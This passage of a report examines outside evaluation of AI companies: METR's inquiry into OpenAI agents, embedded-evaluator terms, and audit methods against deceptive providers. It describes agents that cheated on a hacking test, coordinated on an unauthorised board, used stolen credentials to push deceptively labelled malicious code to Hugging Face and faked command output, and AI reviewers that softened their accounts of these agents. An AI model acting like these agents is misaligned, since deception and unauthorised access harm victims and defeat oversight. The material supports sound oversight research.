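Anthropic received the details in a 26-page report, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. Anyone else has to rely on METR's summary to judge how serious the weaknesses were.

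### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, described earlier, began on July 29 as a two-day visit. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They eventually had six days over three visits, and the extra time changed the sample they worked from.

On the first two visits, the evaluators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, an unauthorised channel through which the agents shared tips on cheating in a hacking test. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The first set would have been a poor basis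 for estimating that proportion, because a search for signs of the break-in tends to pick up agents that joined the attack and miss agents that stayed out.

METR also checked whether the new set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, searched its transcripts for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The check works because the messages didn't depend on the transcript search. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but to hide agents from METR it would have needed to remove the same ones from each.

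The agents were another possible source of error in the records. METR found that agents had faked command output in about 7% of the transcripts, always as a small test. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had also gained administrator rights that could have let them delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but could not rule it out.

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which METR could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR had a record of what the agents had done but could not rerun the events under different conditions. For example, METR suspected that impossible tasks had pushed the agents towards cheating, but it could not test this by giving the same model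 only solvable tasks and checking whether it still cheated.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question could have helped OpenAI by shifting some blame to the test, but it was also reasonable, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

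METR could not investigate three questions that were at least as important as those it studied: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, METR studied in detail one case that was already famous, and we can't learn from its inquiry what the other 79 were like.

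OpenAI said it chose June 26 because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the software store that hosted the board, and July 13 because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. METR's transcripts support the July 13 date, but checking the June 26 date was outside the agreed scope.

The investigators asked to meet the OpenAI researchers working on the incident and spoke in some depth with nine of them. These were presumably the right people to explain the data, but they were less suited to answering questions about how the company had behaved before the attack, which METR had agreed not to ask.

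### Too much to read

The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or around 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would not have finished four transcripts of that length.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could check properly. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

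AI reviewers chose which excerpts the investigators would read, which added a second stage of selection after OpenAI's. METR found that these reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR warns that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or may make them seem more impressive than they were. It saw no sign that the reviewers had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

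METR believes it could not have done the inquiry in the time it had without AI help. More people or more weeks could have reduced the problem, as perhaps could a model that had not been involved. For the last visit, OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. But faster processing produces more AI analysis to check, and the investigators still had only two days.

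OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions.

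### A second team in the same weeks

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each had another researcher at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, and they worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

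METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They reviewed the system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. Like tests of an early checkpoint, their results may therefore not apply to later versions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose the redactions. The Hugging Face inquiry overlapped with this one and involved the same company and nonprofits, but in that inquiry METR could tell readers when something important was missing.

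### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

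At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the one-page accord has no rules on how companies should arrange it. Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control over their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

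In the negotiations that followed, the companies were less generous than in their pledges. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

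Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when the firm was new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But as recently as June, it had required METR to get its approval for a post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

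The companies' fear of revealing trade secrets is reasonable, and the dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method halves the computing power needed for a model, a rival would want to know about it, and an evaluator would want to report it because it affects how soon more dangerous models might arrive. A rule that protects trade secrets will sometimes remove the evidence readers most need, even if the company applies it honestly.

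Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, control over access could give the companies leverage over what evaluators report.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

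METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has employee-like access to Anthropic's internal systems. Evaluators in the middle tier can't look through those systems as METR can. They can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may dispute. Evaluators in the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow investigations, and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished.

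The lowest tier is the most like an arranged visit. The agreed task limits what the evaluator sees, and a veto over publication could keep a bad result from the public. Anthropic says this is because it needs time to build a working relationship with new evaluators. But an evaluator who hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to be agreeable in the meantime, whether or not Anthropic intends this.

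In the top tier, METR has much more control over its sample. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An evaluator who can approach anyone and follow up on what she hears no longer depends on the company to choose her interviewees.

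Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, and two of these exclusions could affect METR's conclusions. Without customer data, METR can't directly check how often a model misbehaves in ordinary conversations, the comparison OpenAI's replay study depended on. Architecture matters too, as it did when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Reuters describes the three categories as things METR cannot see, while UA.News describes them as things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because an evaluator who has seen the architecture can take it into account even if she can't publish it.

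Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and a process developed over decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people with employee-level access will face the same volume of documents as an employee and will leave much of it unread.

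He is probably right, but it matters who decides which documents go unread. METR can read the documents that look most worrying or pick some at random, and it can tell readers what it skipped. An evaluator who receives a folder from the company can't do any of this for documents outside it.

### What readers could see in November

On November 5, METR published two reports on its work at Anthropic. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's development of new AI. METR had already published a proposal for assessing this question, along with others on alignment and on whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, so the question was not simply one that suited Anthropic.

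METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this finding covered several models that Anthropic had not released. An evaluator limited to public models might have missed much of the acceleration.

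METR also used staff interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. Employees with access to the most capable internal model said that, on average, it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number is not very reliable, because people often misjudge their own productivity and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer a poll. But a Slack poll can reach people whom no manager has chosen, and an evaluator with only an ordinary API account could not collect this sort of evidence.

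The published report contains much less than METR saw. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Its right to redact looks broader than the narrow redactions announced in October, possibly because the 11-week investigation had started before then.

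Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one of the missing parts is the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers learn that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but don't get the analysis behind that statement. This omission seems especially unfortunate because the absence of bottlenecks is a large part of the case for expecting further acceleration.

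METR could say where Anthropic had removed something, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table how much is missing, but they cannot check METR's interpretation. This limitation matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The second report is more encouraging about METR's independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the company's August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this awkward finding, which is better evidence of METR's freedom than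 the promise of no veto. However, Anthropic may be less willing to accept publication of a finding that would delay a product.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the evaluators would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed. It described the work as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

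The table draws on OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It also uses reports by ITPro and Mother Jones, and an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A dash marks a term missing from these accounts.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication |
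|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with a team of six | Pre-approved staff, and others with OpenAI's involvement | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring agreed in outline | — | — | Findings, after redaction |
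| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests, and how to improve them | — | Pre-approved researchers | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | — | — | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Of the evaluators, METR has the most freedom to decide what to examine within the scope it was given. OpenAI picked the training run that METR will study, its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. METR would not find misbehaviour that appeared only in a smaller run, so a clean result would not apply to smaller runs, though the largest is a sensible place to start. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the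 scope was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

Transluce's question about gaps in OpenAI's tests is useful because a gap could hide a fault from everyone who relies on the tests. However, OpenAI approves which models, safety documents and researchers Transluce has access to. If OpenAI never recorded why it dropped a test, or the person who dropped it isn't among the approved researchers, Transluce may not learn that the test existed.

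Goodfire's work looks the least like an outside evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is poor evidence for the public about how safe they are, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

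### Apollo's terms

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

The third claim is the hardest to support with records that OpenAI selects. In the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. The flagged behaviour excludes any attempts the monitors missed, which matter most for the fourth claim. Apollo also gets access to the monitoring systems and the tools and computing power to run its own tests, which may let it estimate how much the monitors miss. But to find real attempts that nobody noticed, it would also need to search ordinary records of the models' work.

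OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. According to Mother Jones, it also approves individual members of the outside teams in many cases, so it can influence the choice of both the evaluators and the people they question.

The interview rules let Apollo talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Suppose an engineer who hasn't been approved wants to tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If she contacts Apollo herself, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI will then know that she came forward, much as the factory managers in Shanghai and Seoul knew which workers they had fetched for the auditor. Apollo can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, so it can suggest her name if it has some other reason to think of her.

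Even if they do talk, Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a good argument for a rule like this, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and an accusation in a published safety report would be hard to retract. An interview that Apollo can't quote is also still useful, because Apollo can learn from it which logs to ask for. But the rule gives the company under evaluation the first chance to confirm or deny what its own staff say about it. Under an ordinary fact-checking rule, Apollo could publish a disputed claim alongside OpenAI's denial.

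These terms are better than they first appear because Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, so readers will at least know that something is unconfirmed. How much they can infer will depend on how much detail Apollo can give. For example, "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring" could refer to a false rumour, a trade secret or a serious failure. Apollo is also allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Each report will list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

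None of this corrects the initial list of interviewees. As the calculation with 50 approved interviews showed, the choice of interviewees can halve an estimate even if all of them are honest. The most useful figures Apollo could publish about its interviews might therefore be how many people outside the list it asked to see and how many of those requests OpenAI granted.

### The critics, OpenAI's reply and three dismissals

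Many AI safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that their scopes were very narrow. She said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none had access to the company's internal Slack. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots", and asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss the company only with approved colleagues.

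The lack of Slack access is probably the most serious of these complaints. Colleagues mostly write to each other without an evaluator in mind, so their messages can reveal problems that no one would think to put in a folder for evaluators. The messages also include private conversations and gossip, so a company could reasonably want to limit which channels outsiders read. Anthropic evidently found a way to let METR use Slack at least for polls.

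OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company would share what it learned to help establish good practice. OpenAI also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements from the company about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under assessment.

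OpenAI is right that no standard exists for the agreements to break. But the critics were comparing them with what Altman had pledged two months earlier, and Anthropic had already given METR something closer to that. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to, but says the agreements don't meet the pledge. Mother Jones was harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, in a case OpenAI contests.

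The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. They later said they were worried the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

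NPR's story includes OpenAI's defence of the agreements but not its reasons for dismissing the three. Their criticism doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on evaluators, and companies often stay silent about such decisions for legal reasons. The dismissals could still affect the evaluations, because an employee deciding whether to approach Apollo, knowing that Apollo must tell OpenAI, may think of Korbak's dismissal whatever the reason for it.

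OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI announced them, they will end in March 2027.

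## Audit methods: taking the choice of sample away from the developer

A provider that can tell which questions come from an auditor can answer them with one model and serve its customers another. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trick that Reuters reported in 2025. When regulators in Japan searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scams it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not screened its advertisements systematically.

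Computer scientists have studied this problem mostly with models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They usually measure the gap between the approval rates of two groups. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. AI safety tests are more complicated, but the simple case shows how much an auditor can learn from queries alone.

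### When no choice of questions helps

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that may change its model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions as the old one, because she could ask them again. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if her estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to.

Even if an auditor chooses the sample at random, the company can later change how its model treats people outside the sample. Suppose 200 women apply for loans, and the auditor asks for the model's decisions on 100 of them, chosen at random. The model approves 60, so the auditor estimates that it approves about 60% of women, which is probably close. The company could then switch to a model that gives the same 100 answers but rejects the other 100 women, which would lower the true approval rate to 30%.

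She can do much better if she knows what kind of model the company uses. Suppose the company approves everyone above a certain income but won't disclose the cutoff. She can ask about the woman in the middle of the income ranking, then the woman in the middle of the half that still contains the cutoff, and so on. With 200 applicants, eight questions are enough to find the cutoff, which tells her all 200 decisions. If the company keeps using an income cutoff, it can't change any decision without contradicting an earlier answer.

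Yan and Zhang generalise this idea. In their best procedure, the auditor always picks the question that leaves the fewest further questions in the worst case, and stops when every model that fits the answers has nearly the same gap. No other deterministic procedure needs fewer questions in the worst case, but calculating which question to ask is usually impractical, so they also designed a version that is faster to compute but may need more questions.

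Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. With such a model, a decision about one applicant reveals nothing about the next. They prove that the range of gaps the company could switch to is:

range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The range is 2 when the auditor has tested nobody, because the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1. If she tests 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. To narrow it to 0.1, or ten percentage points, she would have to test 95% of both groups. The range depends only on how many people she tests from each group, so no method of choosing whom to test can narrow it more than random sampling does. The same is true if she doesn't know what kind of model the company uses.

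This result means that every strategy, including random sampling, is equally poor at ruling out a later switch to another model. A random sample still gives a good estimate for the model that answered.

Godinot and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models that can't produce every possible pattern, as real models can't, but can fit any answers to the audit questions while still predicting well elsewhere. Many large models can do this. They tested four types of model with 500 combinations of settings on three datasets, in audits that covered a tenth of each dataset. The more flexible the model, the more the company could change the gap after the audit. On two of the datasets, the range came close to its maximum of 2. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than the ability to send a model questions.

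Large language models are more flexible than anything in these experiments. Their answers also vary by chance, so an auditor who repeats a question would have to compare many answers statistically, as in model equality testing.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

The 2026 study by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues assumes a more dishonest provider, one that changes individual answers during the audit. This takes little effort when the provider knows the questions. If an auditor asks 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, the provider can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. Their remedy is to hide the auditor's questions in a longer list:

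1. The provider and the auditor agree on a long list of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment. This is a short code, calculated from the answers, that would expose any later change to them without revealing what they are.
3. The auditor picks some questions at random and fetches only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval. She sends an encrypted request, which the provider combines with its whole table of answers without being able to read it. Only she can decrypt the result.
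4. She calculates the gap and passes or fails the model.

The provider never learns which answers the auditor fetched. Godinot and colleagues say the auditor also learns no more about the model than she would from an ordinary audit of the same size, which matters if the model is a trade secret.

The provider can still cheat by changing answers throughout the list. To catch this, the auditor includes some "canaries", questions whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she put them to the provider's public service. One changed canary exposes the cheating. Her chance of catching it with k canaries is:

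chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × a)^k

Here a is the share of answers the provider changed, and q is the chance that it fails to recognise a canary.

Hiding the questions helps because the provider has to allow for bad luck. If it reduces the gap on the full list to exactly the permitted limit, a random sample will exceed the limit about half the time. It therefore has to aim lower. Godinot and colleagues calculate that it can pass with probability 1 − δ by changing this many answers:

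answers to change = (true gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

N is the size of the smaller group on the full list, and n is its size in the auditor's sample. The square root is the safety margin.

They applied these formulas to three datasets, assuming a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap and pass 80% of the time. Cheating was easiest to detect on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, with race as the protected attribute. In an ordinary audit, the provider would change 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 canaries would detect the cheating 68% of the time. With hidden questions, the provider would change 156 of 2,778 answers, and the canaries would detect it 90% of the time. But on HateDay, a dataset of Twitter posts where the gap was tiny and one group made up only 8% of the list, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

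The true improvement may be smaller. These figures come from the formulas, not from trials against a provider that was trying to cheat. Doubling the length of the list doubles the number of answers the provider must change but not their share, and detection depends on the share. Only the safety margin raises the share, and its formula is very cautious. In all seven comparisons, the margin was larger than the permitted gap, so Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider would remove its whole gap instead of half. That assumption alone doubles the share. The formula gives a number of changes that would be enough, but a provider that calculated its odds more exactly could probably pass with fewer.

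The cryptography takes little time. Each retrieval took about 0.12 seconds from a one-gibibyte table of answers, and 3.6 seconds from a table eight times as large. The longer list adds more work, since hiding 400 questions among 2,000 means that the provider must answer five times as many. The extra work is small for loan decisions, but it would be large for an AI agent that works for hours on each test. A fixed list also doesn't suit tests in which the evaluator's next question depends on the model's last answer.

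The list of questions must also represent real use. Godinot and colleagues let the provider propose the list and the auditor change it. A provider could therefore leave out awkward questions, and even a random sample from the list would then be biased. Canaries are also hard to obtain before release, when the auditor has no public service to compare with.

### Proving that the model has not changed

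An auditor could avoid some of these problems if the developer could prove that customers get the same model she tested. The developer can start by committing to the model's weights, as the provider above commits to its answers. It calculates a short code from the weights and gives the code to the auditor. Changing even one weight would change the code.

The code identifies a set of weights, but doesn't show that they produced a particular answer. A zero-knowledge proof can show this mathematically without revealing the weights. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues note that such methods give strong guarantees, but usually need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing.

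The other way is hardware attestation. A secure chip computes a hash of the program and weights it has loaded, then signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer or auditor can compare the signed hash with the one from the audit. This is usually much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires trust in the manufacturer, and the developer has to run the model on machines that support attestation.

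Neither method proves that the deployed system behaves as it did in the audit. Suppose a model passes while its system prompt tells it to refuse help with hacking, and the developer later deletes that sentence. The weights are the same and the code still matches, but the model now helps hackers. Loosening a filter that runs as a separate program would have a similar effect. The developer could include the prompt and the filters in the code, but then every routine edit to them would change the code, and someone would have to decide whether the old audit still applied.

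These proofs also cover only the answers they accompany. If a developer runs a second copy of the model for its own staff, without attestation or logs, the proofs from its public service will still be valid. To find that copy, an evaluator would need a complete list of the computers running the model.

### Drawing records, people and dates

Evaluators can also take choices away from the host with ordinary sampling methods, some of which need no cryptography.

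| The host's choice | What the evaluator does instead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What to show | Uses test accounts that look like ordinary customers' | She can test only what is on sale, and unusual requests may give her away |
| Who speaks | Draws interviewees at random from the full staff list | She may miss a problem that few people know about |
| Which records to hand over | Draws records at random from the complete log | She will probably miss rare events |
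| Which records to hand over | Checks that the log is complete | She finds only the kinds of omission she thought to check for |
| When the evaluation happens | Chooses the dates herself | Staff know about the visit once she arrives |

The host's fifth choice, what the evaluator may publish, depends on the contract, and no sampling method can change it.

Before an evaluator picks which records to sample from a log, the developer should number every record and commit to the whole log. If the developer knew the chosen numbers before committing, it could put harmless records in those places. The evaluator can then pick numbers with dice or a public lottery draw and check each record she receives against the commitment. To catch rare failures, she can read everything the developer's monitors flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, which may show what the monitors missed.

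A commitment proves that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that the log was complete. The evaluator can test completeness by creating events, such as requests from test accounts, and looking for them in the log. If she creates 60 events and the log is missing 5% of all records at random, the chance that she finds all 60 is less than 5%. But this check won't detect the omission of a whole category of events that she didn't test, such as work by internal agents. She can also compare the log with an independent record, such as the bills for computing time or the agents' message board that METR used.

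Random interviews are better at finding problems that many employees know about than problems known to only a few. If five of a company's 1,000 employees know about a fault, 50 random interviews have only about a 23% chance of reaching any of them. If those five make up one team, interviewing at least one person from every team would reach someone who knows. The list from which interviewees are chosen should also include contractors and people who left recently. Random selection doesn't make people candid, and the employer may still see who was interviewed. But the employer will find it harder to trace a complaint to one person when the evaluator has spoken to 50.

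Letting the evaluator choose the date should help most when a developer could quickly tidy up for a visit and then undo the changes, as in the Las Vegas restaurants. For records, the evaluator can choose dates in the past. If she asks in October for the log of a random week in June, the company can no longer improve how it behaved that week. It also can't edit the log if it committed to it at the time.

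Test accounts are the most direct way to check whether evaluators and customers get the same product. To make the accounts harder to recognize, an evaluator can have different people buy them and mix her tests with everyday requests. But a request for help with a bioweapon stands out from any account, and she can't use an ordinary account to see what a model would do without its safeguards. She therefore still needs the developer's cooperation to measure dangerous capabilities.

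### GovAI's proposals for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published proposals for evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving these evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They would test internal systems directly, talk to staff, and read documents such as incident reports and agents' logs, so that they could check each source against the others. For instance, an interview might show that staff don't follow a written procedure.

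Under the proposal, the developer would grant requests for more information by default and would have to give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. The evaluator would therefore learn more from a refusal. Readers would learn less than the evaluator, because the developer would not have to give its reasons to anyone else. But the evaluator's public report would have to set out its main limitations, which should presumably include any serious refusal.

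Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of timing a visit:

- If the developer decides each time, it may invite evaluators when it expects a good result.
- A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare.
- Visits after particular events, such as a serious incident, depend on the developer to report the event.
- Surprise visits are more likely to show normal conditions but are difficult to organise, because evaluators need vetting, laptops and someone to supervise them.

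They conclude that evaluators should be present continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. This seems right for AI companies, whose systems change quickly. Continuous presence also removes most of the value of preparing for a visit. But staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Evaluators who stay for a long time may also grow too close to their hosts, so colleagues who don't work at the company should review their findings.

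The proposals call for publishing a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information for narrowly defined reasons, but the evaluator would control the text and say whether any redactions affected her conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer block the findings. These clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but the worst results would be the most likely to be blocked. The final recommendations don't include exit clauses.

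The recommendations don't require random sampling. An evaluator with an employee's access could draw her own sample from the logs, which is a large improvement on receiving records the developer chose. But if she spent months following whatever looked interesting, her findings would be poor evidence of how common a problem was.

### What Illinois and the EU require

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The audits begin in January 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power.

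Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check whether the company is following the law's requirements for the framework. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

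Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law requires the company to give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, adds that access is subject to reasonable security protocols.

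Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no rule about who chooses the sample. An auditor could argue that she needs the complete log to draw a fair sample, and the company could reply that a selection is all that is reasonably necessary. Auditing practice supports the auditor's argument. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors normally design their own samples.

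The company still has a lot of influence over the audit. It writes the framework, so it partly decides what counts as compliance. It also chooses and pays the auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before researchers assigned auditors at random. The rules on financial interests reduce the auditor's dependence on the company but don't remove it.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to letting outsiders choose their own data. Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and require platforms to explain how their algorithms work. The article applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so an AI model isn't covered just because it is powerful.

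Independent researchers can also apply for access to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. The researcher describes the data she wants, and a national regulator vets her and sends the platform a formal request. If the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask for changes and must suggest another way to meet the request. The researcher must commit to publishing her results free of charge.

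An auditor with a right to data can ask for a random sample of posts from dates she has chosen, so the platform can't simply choose the posts itself. But the platform still extracts the data, and in the Social Science One project Facebook lost the data of about half of its US users at that step. A platform may also fail to provide the access it owes. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite the Commission's €120 million fine against X in 2025 as an example. They also cite two studies of TikTok's data service for researchers as evidence that such data may not reflect what users see.

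### Objections and replies

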